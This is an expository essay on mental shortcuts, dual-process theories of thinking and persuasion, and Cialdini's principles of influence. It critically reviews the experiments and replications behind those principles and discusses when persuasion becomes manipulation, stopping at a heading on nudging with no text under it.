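# Nudging and persuasion through mental shortcuts: Cialdini's principles, choice architecture and the charge of manipulation

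## Mental shortcuts and two kinds of thinking

A mental shortcut, or heuristic, is a rule of thumb for making a judgement or choice from one or a few cues instead of all the relevant information. People who pick the fuller of two restaurants, or take a tablet because a doctor recommended it, are using one. Whoever controls the cue therefore has some control over the result. The psychologist Robert Cialdini catalogued the ways sellers and fund-raisers exploit this. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed that governments and employers use the same tendencies for people's own benefit, through small changes in how choices are presented. They named these changes nudges. Critics reply that this is manipulation, however kind the motive. The dispute draws on psychology from the 1970s and 1980s and on philosophical terms for the ways one person can influence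 another.

### Why people use shortcuts

Weighing every relevant fact takes more time and attention than people can spare for most decisions. A traveller choosing between two restaurants could read reviews for an hour or pick the more crowded one. The crowd is weaker evidence than the reviews, but it can be seen at a glance and usually carries some information, since the other diners had reasons for their choice. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman credits the general idea to Herbert Simon, who proposed that human rationality is bounded and that people look for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

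Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky systematically studied the errors that such rules produce, in a research programme psychologists call heuristics and biases. *Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) illustrates the use and risk of a shortcut with an analogy from eyesight. The more sharply people see an object, the closer they think it is. This rule has some validity, because within any one scene distant things look less sharp. But it also leads to predictable errors. People overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days.

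Judgements of probability show the same pattern. When people are told that "Steve" is shy, helpful, tidy and fond of detail, they think he is likely to be a librarian because he resembles their picture of one. They overlook how many more farmers there are than librarians. In one experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Both sets of people gave essentially the same probabilities that a given sketch described an engineer. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%. But when they read a sketch written to reveal nothing about the man's profession, they answered 50%, whatever the mix. For anyone whose work is to supply cues, the most important finding in this research is that a useless cue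 led people to disregard good information they already had.

### The framing effect

Wording alone can shift a choice. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some of them read the outcomes as numbers of people living, others as numbers of people dying:

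| Of 100 patients | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | 10 die in treatment, 32 have died by one year, 66 by five |
| Radiation | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five | 0 die in treatment, 23 have died by one year, 78 by five |

The columns describe identical outcomes. Yet *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% of those who read the survival wording preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman argue that radiation's advantage, removing the immediate risk of dying in treatment, seems larger when described as a fall in mortality from 10% to 0% than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less affected than clinic patients.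 The result violates invariance, the principle that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference, which nearly every theory of rational choice assumes. A predictable shift in preference between two such descriptions is called a framing effect.

This example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, reproduced the effect with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger gap: 81% chose surgery under the survival wording and 20% under the mortality wording. But many readers of the mortality version complained about the arithmetic, because they had added 10, 32 and 66 to get 108 deaths among 100 patients. The 66 already includes the earlier deaths. Macchi and Zulato therefore rewrote the text for another group to say that 10 die in treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five. The gap nearly disappeared,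 with 73% choosing surgery under one wording and 71% under the other. They offer misreading as one possible interpretation, and it is plausible.

Framing effects also appear in choices about money, so the evidence for them does not depend on the lung cancer problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In all, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every case, yet only 3% chose it. People had judged the decisions as presented, without combining them. When the experimenters showed the combined gambles, everyone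 picked the better one.

### Fast and slow thinking

The usual explanation for why people take a description as it comes, or judge Steve by resemblance, divides thinking into two kinds. Kahneman gives the best-known version in *Of 2 Minds*, an extract from his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Fast thinking (System 1) is automatic, with little or no effort and no sense of voluntary control. People use it to complete the phrase "bread and …" and to notice hostility in a voice. Slow thinking (System 2) takes attention and effort. Most people need it to multiply 17 by 24, which would be unsafe to attempt while turning left into dense traffic.

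In Kahneman's account, fast thinking constantly produces impressions and impulses, and people mostly go along with them. He considers this efficient because the quick responses are generally good and constant self-questioning would be impossibly tedious. But nobody can switch fast thinking off, and a person may get no hint when it goes wrong. He also warns against taking his two "characters" literally. Saying that System 2 does a calculation is shorthand for saying that the calculation is voluntary and effortful, and does not explain how anyone performs it.

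Other psychologists use the labels Type 1 and Type 2, partly to avoid suggesting that the brain contains exactly two systems. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, collected the features that theorists usually ascribe to each:

| | Fast thinking (Type 1) | Slow thinking (Type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | not needed | needed |
| Speed | fast | slow |
| Capacity | high, many processes at once | limited, one step at a time |
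| Awareness | nonconscious | conscious |
| Control | automatic | controlled |
| Basis | association | rules |
| Typical answers | biased | correct by the standards of logic or probability |
| Link with cognitive ability | none | people of higher ability do better |

Evans and Stanovich use only a few of these features to define the two kinds of thinking. They define slow thinking as thinking that relies heavily on working memory, the small store in which people hold material while they work on it, and that lets them reason about hypothetical situations. Fast thinking runs automatically, without using working memory. The remaining rows describe tendencies with many exceptions, since slow thinking can produce a quick answer or a wrong one. Some of their colleagues doubt that the division is valid at all.

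Using a shortcut is also different from thinking fast, though writers on persuasion often treat them as the same. A patient with no medical training may think at length before concluding that her best course is to trust the surgeon, even though she is then relying on a single cue, the surgeon's expertise.

### Two models of persuasion

Around 1980, social psychologists built the same division into theories of persuasion. Two of these theories inspired most later work on the subject, according to Kruglanski and Thompson (1999). Both hold that a message can persuade in two qualitatively different ways.

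Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people try to understand and evaluate the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they accept or reject the conclusion by a simple rule. Her examples are that experts can usually be believed, that people generally agree with those they like, and that a message most of the audience rejects is probably a poor one. These rules save effort but are less reliable than evaluating the arguments, so she expected people to use them when being right matters little to them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) add that systematic processing requires both motivation and ability, which includes having the time and knowledge to do it.

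To test the idea, Chaiken had 207 undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unwelcome proposal, such as a switch to a three-term year. Depending on the version, he praised or insulted students and gave two or six arguments. Students who expected to discuss the proposal at a later session were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and his likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss another topic were more persuaded when he was likable, regardless of how many arguments he gave.

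Richard Petty and John Cacioppo similarly distinguished a central route to persuasion, through careful thought about the arguments, from a peripheral route, through cues that surround the message. The peripheral route covers more than rules of thumb, since it includes merely associating an idea with something pleasant, such as food. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, identified a flaw in Chaiken's experiment. The number of arguments can itself serve as a cue, because a reader can notice that there are six without thinking about any of them.

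They therefore kept the number of arguments fixed at eight and varied their quality. 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. The arguments were either strong (statistics and data) or weak (quotations and anecdotes), and the supposed source was either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Half the students believed the examination might start the following year, and the other half believed it might start in ten years, long after they had left. Argument quality had more effect on the students who might have to sit the examination. The prestige of the source raised agreement significantly only among those who would not have to sit it.

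This is a cleaner test than Chaiken's, and it supports the same conclusion that people rely more on cues when an issue does not affect them personally. It does not show that cues and arguments work independently, because people also judge a source by its arguments. Students who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker as better qualified than students who heard the weak ones did (7.6 to 4.9 on an 11-point scale). That gap was wider than the one between the professor's commission and the high school class (6.8 to 5.7).

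Using the peripheral route is not a character flaw either. Petty and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it may be irrational to scrutinise all the contrary messages that arrive in a day, since doing so would leave no attention for anything else. But opinions that people form by thinking about arguments tend to last longer and predict their behaviour better than opinions formed through the peripheral route. This makes the peripheral route less useful for a public health campaign, but hardly matters to a seller who needs a single signature.

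### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Philosophers classify influence by a different standard: how it treats the person being influenced. Rational persuasion offers someone reasons to assess, while coercion leaves no acceptable alternative, typically because of a threat. Manipulation falls somewhere between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor could convince a patient that he needs a drug, or could force him to take it. But she might also let him see that she will be upset if he refuses, and he might give in, unconvinced, to keep on good terms with her. He would then have agreed without being forced or given a reason to take the drug. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation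 "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

Many kinds of influence fall between rational persuasion and coercion. They include nagging, guilt trips and flattery, but also wearing a good suit to a job interview, which few people would call manipulative. Philosophers dispute what separates manipulation from innocent forms of influence, and some doubt that a single definition can capture the difference. The word "manipulation" also usually implies blame, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. Anyone who counts all these kinds of influence as manipulation, and holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion is ever permissible.

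Much of the argument about nudges associates slow thinking with rational persuasion and fast thinking with manipulation. According to Weijers, de Koning and Paas (2020), in *Nudging in education*, nudge theory's central assumption is that policy should accept the failings of fast thinking and use them to good effect. de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, observe that both supporters and critics believe nudges work because they act on people who are not deliberating, and that researchers have yet to establish whether this is true.

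The claim that influence techniques work by supplying the cue for a shortcut raises a factual question and a moral one. A surgeon who believes an operation is best for her patient might tell him that 90 in 100 people survive it, without stating how many die. Experiments can test whether her wording influences him, and whether it does so through a quick impression, a misreading or a considered guess that she is recommending the operation. If they showed that it worked through a quick impression, she would still have told him something true, possibly for his good, and whether she had wronged him would remain an open question. Evidence that he had thought slowly would not by itself clear her, since a surgeon who invents her figures wrongs her patient even if he reasons from them with great care.

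## Cialdini's principles of influence

Salespeople and fund-raisers used people's mental shortcuts long before psychologists ran experiments on those shortcuts. Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, began with experiments on what makes people agree to a request. He recalls in *Influence* that he could not tell from these experiments how much his findings mattered off campus. So for nearly three years he also studied compliance professionals, his term for the salespeople, fund-raisers, recruiters and advertisers who make a living by getting others to say yes. He interviewed some of them, read their sales manuals, and talked to fraud-squad officers and consumer agencies. Most often he used a false identity, answering newspaper advertisements for sales trainees so that companies selling encyclopedias, vacuum cleaners or dance lessons would teach him their methods.

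Cialdini found thousands of tactics and concluded that most draw on six general tendencies: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. Much later he added unity as a seventh principle of influence. He gave no chapter to self-interest, the wish to get the most and pay the least, because he thought it too obvious to need one.

Cialdini trusted the professionals because their methods had gone through a kind of natural selection. Rhoads and Cialdini argue in *The Business of Influence* that people whose income depends on a yes keep the procedures that work and teach them to trainees, while those whose procedures fail either drop them or go out of business. Procedures shared by many unrelated trades should therefore reveal something general about how people decide. This is a good way to find possible principles of influence, but it doesn't measure their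 effects well. A sales pitch has many parts, and its survival shows only that the whole pitch works, which may be due more to the product than to the free gift at the start. Separating these effects requires varying the parts one at a time. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1995 field study of department store clerks that did something like this, in which each of the six principles significantly increased clothing sales.

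### Trigger features

Cialdini bases his account of how the principles work on ethology, the study of animals in their natural settings. A turkey hen warms, cleans and guards her chicks almost entirely in response to their "cheep-cheep" sound. She ignores a chick that does not make the sound, and sometimes kills it. The animal behaviourist M. W. Fox described an experiment with a stuffed polecat, a natural enemy of turkeys. When the experimenters used a string to pull the polecat towards a hen, she attacked it at once. When they put a recorder inside it that played the chicks' sound, she gathered the polecat underneath her. She attacked again when they switched the recorder off.

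Ethologists call such a routine a fixed-action pattern, a sequence of behaviour that runs in virtually the same form and order every time. A single cue, the trigger feature, sets it off, and this cue may be a very small part of the animal that normally carries it. A male robin defending his territory will attack a clump of red breast feathers but virtually ignore a perfect stuffed robin without them.

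Cialdini's best-known human example comes from a friend who ran an Indian jewellery shop in Arizona. At the height of the tourist season, she could not sell some turquoise pieces, although they were good for the price. She moved them to a more central display and told her staff to push them, but neither worked. Before leaving on a buying trip, she scribbled a note telling her head saleswoman to sell everything in the case at "price × ½". The saleswoman read the ½ as a 2, and every piece sold at twice the original price. Cialdini argues that the customers, mostly well-off holidaymakers who knew little about turquoise, relied on the rule that expensive things are good, so price acted as a trigger feature for quality.

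The story illustrates the idea but is hardly evidence for it, since nobody knows what would have sold that week at the old price. Another of Cialdini's examples at least includes a comparison. A tyre company mailed some coupons that offered no saving because of a printing error, and they drew as many customers as the correct ones. He also cites Ellen Langer's experiment with people queuing at a photocopier.

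The comparison with animals fits people only in part. A hen answers the chicks' call without having learned to, whereas the tourists had learned from years of buying things that more expensive goods were usually better. Although this rule misled them, Cialdini suggests that relying on price alone may be the most rational policy over a lifetime. The hen's rule is sound too, because under normal conditions only a healthy chick makes the noise.

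Shortcuts are dangerous when others copy the cues that trigger them. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the courtship flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Cialdini thinks people are just as vulnerable to anyone who understands their shortcuts better than they do.

### Reciprocity

People feel obliged to return what others have given them, and those who take without giving soon lose their friends. Sociologists have found some version of this obligation in every human society. It lets people give first, expecting the favour to be returned, so neighbours can move each other's heavy desks or share lifts to work.

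The simplest technique is to give something before asking. Rhoads and Cialdini report that an American veterans' charity raised its response rate from 18% to 35% by enclosing a few cents' worth of personalised address labels with its appeal. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Dennis Regan, Joe, an assistant posing as a participant, gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets from him. Those who had received a cola bought significantly more, and on average Joe earned back five times what he had spent. Among participants who had received nothing, those who liked Joe more bought more tickets, but those who had received a cola bought as many whether they liked him or not.

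For reciprocity to work, the gift has to come first and without conditions. In a 1992 study of a postal survey, 52% of people replied when the researchers enclosed a $5 cheque. When they promised $50 for a completed survey, 23% replied, hardly more than the 21% who replied when offered nothing. If people were replying for the money, the $50 should have worked better. Most of those who received the $5 but did not fill in the survey never cashed the cheque. Scientific American reports the same pattern in hotels. Promising to donate to an environmental cause if guests reused their towels had no effect, but telling guests that the hotel had already donated raised reuse by 45%.

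A concession can also make people feel obliged to concede something in return. The door-in-the-face technique relies on this by following a large request, once refused, with a smaller one. Cialdini once turned down a Boy Scout who was selling circus tickets at $5 each, then bought two of the $1 chocolate bars the boy suggested instead, although he does not like chocolate bars. The episode led him and his colleagues to run an experiment, published in 1975. They stopped people in Tempe, Arizona, and asked them to accompany a group of juvenile delinquents on a day trip to the zoo. Only 17% agreed. They first asked others to work as a counsellor to a young offender for two hours a week, for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% agreed when the researchers then asked about the zoo trip.

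The original study was small, with 72 students. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated it in Germany and found similar rates of agreement. They approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to Oliver Genschow's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He notes there that this is one replication of one finding, but it is a strong one because it included more than five times as many people as the original and took place on another continent 45 years later.

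It is less certain why the technique works. Miller (1976) pointed out that people might agree to the second request because it seems small next to the first, rather than because they feel they owe a concession. Genschow and colleagues favour the reciprocity explanation. In their study, people who first heard a similarly small request agreed to the zoo trip less often than people who had first refused the extreme request. This rules out the idea that making any two requests in a row is enough, but not Miller's explanation, since two small requests provide no contrast either.

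*To comply or not comply* (1975) reports a telephone experiment in which researchers asked 32 people to answer 50 questions, a request large enough to ensure refusal. A different organisation then asked them to answer 30. Only 21.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of people who had received no earlier call. If the large request worked merely by making 30 questions seem few, it should have helped the second organisation too. Under reciprocity, it should not have helped, because the second organisation had made no concession for people to return. The groups were small, and the contrast may have faded between the calls, but the result favours reciprocity.

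Two studies suggest that people do not resent the technique afterwards. In 1976, Cialdini and a colleague asked students to give blood. Of those who had first refused to donate every week for a year, 55% agreed to donate once, compared with 33% of those who heard only the smaller request. When the students came to the blood centre, the researchers asked whether they could telephone them about donating again. Among those who had heard the larger request first, 84% gave their number, compared with 43% of the others. Students who felt tricked may have stayed at home, so these figures probably understate any resentment. But in a UCLA experiment in which pairs bargained over how to divide $15, people whose opponent started with an extreme demand and then backed down were more satisfied, and felt more responsible for the terms, than people whose opponent asked for a moderate share from the start.

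### Commitment and consistency

Once people have taken a stand, they tend to act in line with it. Doing so saves them from reopening every decision, and it makes them predictable to others. The foot-in-the-door technique makes use of this by asking for something small before asking for something large. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it in 1966 in two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In one, they telephoned 156 housewives and later asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. In the other, they asked residents to put up with a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front garden for a week or more. Two weeks earlier, a different set of researchers had made a small request to most of these residents. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* gives the results:

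| Large request | First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Garden sign | Request to display a 3-inch safe-driving sign | 76% |
| Garden sign | Request to display a "Keep California Beautiful" sign, or to sign a petition on either subject | 47% |
| Garden sign | None | under 20% |
| Household products | Survey questions, asked and answered | 52.8% |
| Household products | Request to answer questions, which never followed | 33.3% |
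| Household products | Description of the organisation only | 27.8% |
| Household products | None | 22% |

A W. W. Norton textbook gives 17% as the share of people who agreed to the garden sign without a first request. The percentages for people who received a small request first include those who refused it, as Macmillan Learning points out, though textbooks usually describe the whole group as having agreed. In the telephone experiment, about a third refused the small request, and none of them later agreed to the large one. Freedman and Fraser were right to count them, because people who agree to a first request are probably more obliging to begin with, and comparing only them with an unselected group would have exaggerated the effect.

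Later studies found the same effect. In *To comply or not comply*, 51.9% of people who had first received a small request agreed to the 30 questions, compared with 33.3% of those who had not, even though the second request came from a different organisation. In Israel, researchers asked the residents of some flats to sign a petition for a recreation centre for the mentally handicapped, and nearly all did. Two weeks later, 92% of them gave money to the cause, compared with 53% of neighbours who had not been asked to sign.

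Freedman and Fraser thought that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves. People who sign a petition, for example, come to think of themselves as supporters of good causes. This would explain why displaying a small sign about litter made people more willing to display a large one about driving. In a 1995 experiment, doing a small favour did make people think of themselves as more helpful, but that change did not account for their later agreement.

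The wish to be consistent may matter more. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured how much people valued consistency, then tested by telephone whether a small first request made them more likely to agree to a long questionnaire. Among those who valued consistency highly, it raised agreement from 50% to 66%. Among the rest it did not help, with 68% agreeing after the first request and 71% without it. The first request therefore raised agreement among people who valued consistency highly only to about the level of everyone else.

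Car dealers use a cruder method called low-balling. They offer a car at an attractive price, let the customer decide to buy it and perhaps take it home overnight, then claim the price was miscalculated and raise it. Many customers still buy the car. In a French study, 85% of smokers who had already agreed to take part and set a date kept to their agreement after learning they would have to go 18 hours without smoking. Among smokers who were told this first, only 12% agreed to take part.

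Rhoads and Cialdini also claim that commitment changes what people think as well as what they do, since people regard something more favourably after actively choosing it. Much of the support for such claims comes from research on cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and will change an attitude to relieve the discomfort. The most popular experiment in this research is the induced-compliance paradigm. Students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, and the experimenter either tells them to do it or reminds them that they are free to refuse. In theory, only those who felt free should move towards the essay's position, because the others can blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

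*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most of the laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees. The reminder made students feel much freer to decline, as intended (6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 without it). But it made no difference to their opinion of the policy, which averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. Students who had written about something else averaged 2.14, so arguing for the policy softened their opposition slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 1983 experiment on which the replication was modelled reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations from just 30 students.

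Critics replied that even the students without the reminder had felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this is possible, but answer that students in the "low-choice" groups of nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and those studies had all claimed to support the theory. They also stress that they tested one procedure and did not refute dissonance theory as a whole. The foot-in-the-door evidence for Cialdini's principle still stands, because it never depended on essays or attitudes. But the claim that a freely made commitment changes a person's opinions has lost much of its support, and the small change that did occur may only mean that students found some of their own arguments convincing.

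### Social proof

People often decide what to do by looking at what others do, particularly when they are unsure. Other people's behaviour usually carries some information, as when a restaurant is crowded. Advertisers exploit this by calling a product the best-selling or fastest-growing of its kind.

Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, tested social proof outside the laboratory. They had noticed that hotel cards asking guests to reuse their towels appealed to the environment and never to what other guests did. In a hotel in the American Southwest, they randomly assigned 190 rooms to one of two signs. One asked guests to show respect for nature, and the other asked them to join the almost 75% of fellow guests who reused their towels. Room attendants recorded whether guests staying at least two nights reused a towel on the first day they could. The rate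 was 35.1% with the environmental sign and 44.1% with the sign about other guests, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

The 75% figure came from the company that supplies such cards and referred to guests who reused a towel at any time during their stay. Goldstein and colleagues looked only at the first day and ignored towels on door hooks, so their rates were bound to be lower.

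A second experiment in the same hotel compared different reference groups. When the sign said that 75% of the guests who had stayed "in this room" reused their towels, the reuse rate was 49.3%. The combined rate for signs about hotel guests in general, citizens, or men and women was 42.8%, and the rate for the environmental sign was 37.2%. The effect of the "in this room" sign was the most surprising result, because a room's earlier occupants are no better a guide to proper behaviour than the guests next door.

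Other researchers have had trouble repeating it. Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, ran two experiments in German hotels. In the larger one, with 724 observations, 81.9% of guests reused towels when the sign mentioned other guests, and 83.7% when it mentioned only the environment. The same-room sign did worse than the general one (78.0% against 85.6%). The signs had less room to improve behavior than in the United States because so many guests already reused their towels. But the message should still have been news to them, because local people whom Bohner and Schlüter asked beforehand guessed on average that only 46% of guests reused their towels.

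They also describe two earlier attempts. At an American resort, a statement about what most guests did had no effect alone, even with nearly 400 observations per sign. It helped only when combined with a statement that guests approved of saving energy. In the Alps, guests used 1.05 towels per person per day with a same-room sign, 1.32 with an environmental sign and 1.63 with a general one.

In 2016 three statisticians and psychologists combined seven studies of hotel towel reuse and reported strong support for social proof, with the data 37 times as likely if the effect was real as if there was none. Carlsson (2017) showed that this figure was wrong. The team had pooled all the guests into one data set, although the studies differed in how many people normally reused their towels and in how many saw each sign. As a result, adding a third study with a smaller effect than the first two raised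 the combined effect. In Carlsson's reanalysis the ratio fell to between 7 and 12 on the assumption that the true effect was identical in every hotel. Allowing even modest differences between hotels could bring it below 3, which is inconclusive. There was no sign of publication bias. On this evidence, telling guests what others do may help a little in some hotels, but nobody can reliably say which ones.

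### Liking

People say yes more readily to someone they like. A friend has less reason to cheat them than a stranger, and is more likely to know what suits them. The classic commercial example is the Tupperware party, where guests buy plastic food containers at a friend's home. The party also draws on reciprocity. It opens with games for small Tupperware prizes, and guests who win nothing pick something from a grab bag, so everyone has received a gift before the selling starts.

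In Regan's raffle experiment, liking Joe influenced people only when he had not given them anything. In Chaiken's experiment, the likable administrator was more persuasive than the unlikable one only among students who did not expect to discuss his proposal. Sellers who rely on charm should therefore do best with small purchases.

### Authority

Children learn to follow parents and teachers, who know more than they do and control rewards and punishments. Adults go on deferring to doctors, officials and experts, mostly with good results. Stanley Milgram ran the most famous experiments on this deference in the 1960s. A scientist in a laboratory coat told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly dangerous electric shocks, and 65% continued until they had given the strongest one. In one variation, the scientist and the victim exchanged scripts, so the scientist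 told participants to stop while the victim urged them to continue. Nobody gave another shock. The words were the same in both versions, so the difference in obedience came from who said them.

The symbols of authority can often be enough to persuade people. In a 1966 study, a man telephoned hospital nurses, claimed to be a doctor, and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. None of the nurses had met him, and the order broke four hospital rules, but 95% were ready to obey. Nurses obeyed less often in later studies that changed the request or used a drug they knew. Clothes can also signal authority. In a 1955 experiment, three and a half times as many pedestrians followed a man across the road against the traffic when he wore a business suit as when he wore a work shirt and trousers.

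A 1996 study of mock jurors shows when people fall back on this shortcut. The jurors had to decide whether a chemical had caused a worker's cancer, and they heard from an expert witness with either outstanding or moderate credentials. The better-qualified witness was more persuasive only when he used technical terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis" instead of plain language. The researchers suggested that jurors judged the evidence for themselves when they could follow it and otherwise relied on the witness's reputation. This is a problem for courts because an expert may gain by being obscure, though it is reasonable for jurors who cannot understand the testimony to consider how much the witness knows.

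### Scarcity

Things seem more attractive when they are hard to get. In a 1975 experiment, people tasted chocolate chip cookies from a jar that held either ten or two. All the cookies came from the same box, but people with only two found them more desirable and thought they should cost more. Others received a jar of ten, which the experimenters then swapped for a jar of two, explaining that other participants had wanted so many. These people gave the highest ratings.

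Rhoads and Cialdini offer two explanations for the appeal of scarce things. First, scarcity is a fair guide to quality, because things that are hard to obtain are often better. Second, people feel reactance, the urge to hold on to a freedom when something threatens it. After Miami banned phosphate detergents, its residents rated them as gentler and more effective than people did in Tampa, where they were still on sale. Miami residents even thought the detergents poured more easily. According to the reactance explanation, people first want the banned product and then credit it with qualities that would justify wanting it.

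Sellers usually invoke scarcity by limiting the number of items or setting a deadline, and online shops now have their own versions of these techniques. Cialdini came across a photography company that urged parents to buy every picture of their children, saying it would burn the unsold ones within 24 hours. A vacuum cleaner company taught its trainees to say that they could visit each family only once. This was untrue, since any salesperson would gladly come back to make a sale.

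### Unity

Cialdini added a seventh principle, unity, in *Pre-Suasion* (2016) and gave it a chapter in the 2021 edition of *Influence*. People tend to say yes to those who share an identity with them, such as family, nationality or religion. Unity differs from liking, which can rest on similar tastes or a pleasant manner. For example, a man may lend money to a brother he dislikes. Saying yes to members of one's own group is usually beneficial because they depend on one another and will meet again. A persuader can use unity by mentioning a common home town, or by calling strangers brothers and sisters.

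Earlier research gives mixed support to the idea that shared membership creates obligations. In one study, Citibank employees in four countries explained why they would help a colleague with a task. Those in the United States thought about what the colleague had recently done for them, which is reciprocity. Those in China considered whether the colleague had ties to someone in their own unit, especially someone senior. Those in Spain considered whether the colleague had a connection with their friends, and those in Germany whether the rules required them to help. Shared membership therefore does create obligations, but they are stronger in some countries than in others.

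The results from the hotel signs are less encouraging. Bohner and Schlüter note that people had rated being a citizen, or being a man or a woman, as far more important to their identity than being a guest in a particular room. Yet the signs that invoked citizenship or gender did worse than the same-room sign. However, reusing towels is a weak test of group loyalty, and the request came from a sign on a towel rack rather than from a fellow member.

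### Honest and counterfeit cues

In the epilogue to *Influence*, Cialdini accepts the use of these principles to make money, provided the cues are true. An advertiser who truthfully says that a toothpaste is the most popular brand gives shoppers useful evidence and saves them some effort, and Cialdini regards that advertiser as an ally. He regards an advertiser who hires actors to play enthusiastic customers in "unrehearsed" interviews as an exploiter. In later work he compares honest persuaders to detectives, who find a principle already present in the situation and draw attention to it, and dishonest ones to smugglers, who bring in a principle that does not belong there.

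Cialdini's main argument against counterfeiting cues is that it hurts everybody. Shortcuts work only while most cues are reliable. Every fake testimonial makes genuine ones less informative, so people must eventually either check everything for themselves or accept being wrong more often. He therefore wants consumers to respond with boycotts and complaints, even when they have lost almost nothing themselves. The argument identifies an easily overlooked harm to people who never met the liar. It is less good at explaining what is wrong with a fraud that nobody discovers. Such a fraud would leave public trust intact, but the buyer of the useless product would still have a grievance.

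The rule gives clear and sensible answers in many of the cases above. It rules out the caller's pretence of being a doctor, the dealer's imaginary error and the vacuum cleaner company's single visit. It also raises a doubt about the towel research. In their second experiment, Goldstein and colleagues attributed the 75% to what they call an "ostensible" study, and gave the same figure for every room. At the American resort where other researchers measured reuse room by room, the true rates ran from 33% to 92%. Signs there that gave each room its real figure did not raise reuse above that of a control group. The hotels and the wording differed, so this does not prove that the effect needs a convenient number. But a hotel that wanted to copy the most successful sign and stay within Cialdini's rule would first have to measure its guests' towel reuse.

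Scarcity and price are harder to judge because a seller can make the cue true. A manufacturer can produce only 500 copies of a watch in order to call it a limited edition, the photography company could really burn the pictures, and nobody in the turquoise shop lied about the price. But these cues are worth following only when the price is high because the stone is good, or the product is scarce because other buyers want it. The rule permits all of these practices if "true" means only that the seller has said nothing false, but it forbids a large part of ordinary marketing if the cue must also be a fair sign of quality. The second reading fits Cialdini's argument better, since shoppers misled by an artificial shortage will trust real ones less.

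Reciprocity does not fit on either reading. The popularity of a toothpaste, a doctor's advice and a shortage of tickets can all be evidence about the thing on offer, but a gift of cola is not evidence about a raffle. Joe's gift was real and he told no lies about it, yet it made people feel indebted, and those who disliked him bought as many tickets as those who liked him. A long-standing friendship with the host of a Tupperware party is a similar case, because it may be sincere and still reveal little about the containers.

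The best defence of Cialdini's rule is that a gift meant to extract a purchase is not a real favour. He advises readers to accept free samples and inspections in good faith, but to feel no obligation once they recognise them as sales devices. This defence works well for the zoo experiment. The researchers who asked for two years of unpaid counselling were counting on a refusal, so they gave up nothing, whereas the Boy Scout may honestly have hoped to sell circus tickets, in which case his retreat to chocolate was a real concession. But the defence turns a question about facts into one about motives, and it fails when the motive is obvious. Everyone who finds address labels beside the donation form in a charity's mailing knows why they are there, yet the labels still nearly doubled the response.

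Returning a favour is arguably not a mistake like the one the tourists made about the turquoise, because an obligation is a reason to act. The people who left their $5 cheques uncashed seem to have understood the offer and declined it. But a cheque is easy to ignore, and this defence is weaker when the gift is hard to refuse or the return is out of proportion to it. Whether the exchange is fair depends on how free the recipient was to refuse the gift and how much the seller then asks for. A seller who gives first chooses both, and so can treat the recipient unfairly without giving any false cues.

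## Thaler and Sunstein's case for nudging

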